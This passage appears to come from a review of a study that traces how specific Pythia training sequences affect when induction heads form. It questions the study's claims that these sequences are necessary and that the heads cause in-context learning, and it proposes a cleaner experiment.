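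They therefore tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, keeping the original settings and data order. In some runs they deleted the top-scoring sequences, at most about a tenth of the data from that period, by blocking their gradients. In others they added a second copy of each. Deleting these sequences delayed the head's formation and duplicating them sped it up, while the same changes to random sequences had little effect. They found the same pattern when they targeted previous-token heads.

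Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the choice of examples. Adding text that matched the selected examples in repeated word sequences, subject area and other properties had a weaker effect. Program-generated text that imitated the selected patterns also worked. Patterns found with the 14-million-weight model raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16% by the end of the period studied.

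### Necessary for what?

Deleting the selected examples made the heads form later, but they eventually reached similar scores with or without those examples. Chen, Luo and Pan say that the deletions show the examples to be necessary for the circuit's development. Their results support only the weaker claim that the examples were necessary for the heads to form as early as they did.

Two other findings support this. The top tenth of examples accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, so at least half came from the rest. And when the researchers blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the examples in the critical period, the induction score still rose noticeably. They accept that the final heads are a collective product of the training data. These results don't show whether induction heads need repetitive text of some kind, because the remaining examples also contained repetition.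 Testing that would require removing repetition from the whole dataset.

The delay could have had lasting effects even if the final scores are similar. The experiments on syntactic attention show that the timing of one structure can affect which others develop. A single head's score can also be a poor guide to the whole mechanism. In the 160-million-weight model, an intervention lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. This resembles self-repair after an ablation, but it happened through changes to the weights.

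### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

In the same retraining runs, in-context learning was weaker when deletion had held back the induction heads and stronger when duplication had advanced them. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but add that a hidden common cause remains possible.

The experiment does show that the selected *data* affect both. But the researchers changed the data, not the heads, and repetitive text could improve in-context learning in other ways, for example by training MLPs or other kinds of head to use earlier text. Suppose that duplicating the examples raises the induction score by 0.1 and in-context learning by 0.05 nats. Two explanations fit equally well:

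- The heads produce the whole gain, at half a nat per unit of induction score.
- The extra data strengthen the heads and, separately, another mechanism that produces the whole gain.

Running the experiment in both directions doesn't help to choose between the two mechanisms, since deleting the data would weaken the second one as well. Restricting the formula to the head's weights doesn't help either. The restriction affects which examples the researchers select, but training on those examples changes the entire network.

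Other evidence makes the first explanation more plausible, at least in part. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Their smeared-key experiment also weakens an alternative they had raised, the possibility that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers and that this ability produces both induction heads and other forms of in-context learning. A one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, yet it still developed in-context learning with smeared keys.

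This evidence is strongest for small models early in training, and the heads' role may change later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) in which some induction heads turn into "function vector" heads, which come to dominate learning from examples in the prompt. An experiment on how induction heads form could therefore show that they matter for acquiring in-context learning without showing that the finished model still relies on them.

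A more direct test would duplicate the repetitive examples while preventing every head from developing the induction pattern, and compare the result with a run that has the same restriction but no duplicates. If the duplicates still improved in-context learning, they would have to act through something other than induction heads. If they didn't, the evidence that they act through these heads would be much stronger, provided that the restriction left other uses of attention intact. Restricting only the strongest head wouldn't be enough, since Singh and colleagues found that any of the eight heads in their model's second layer could learn the task alone.
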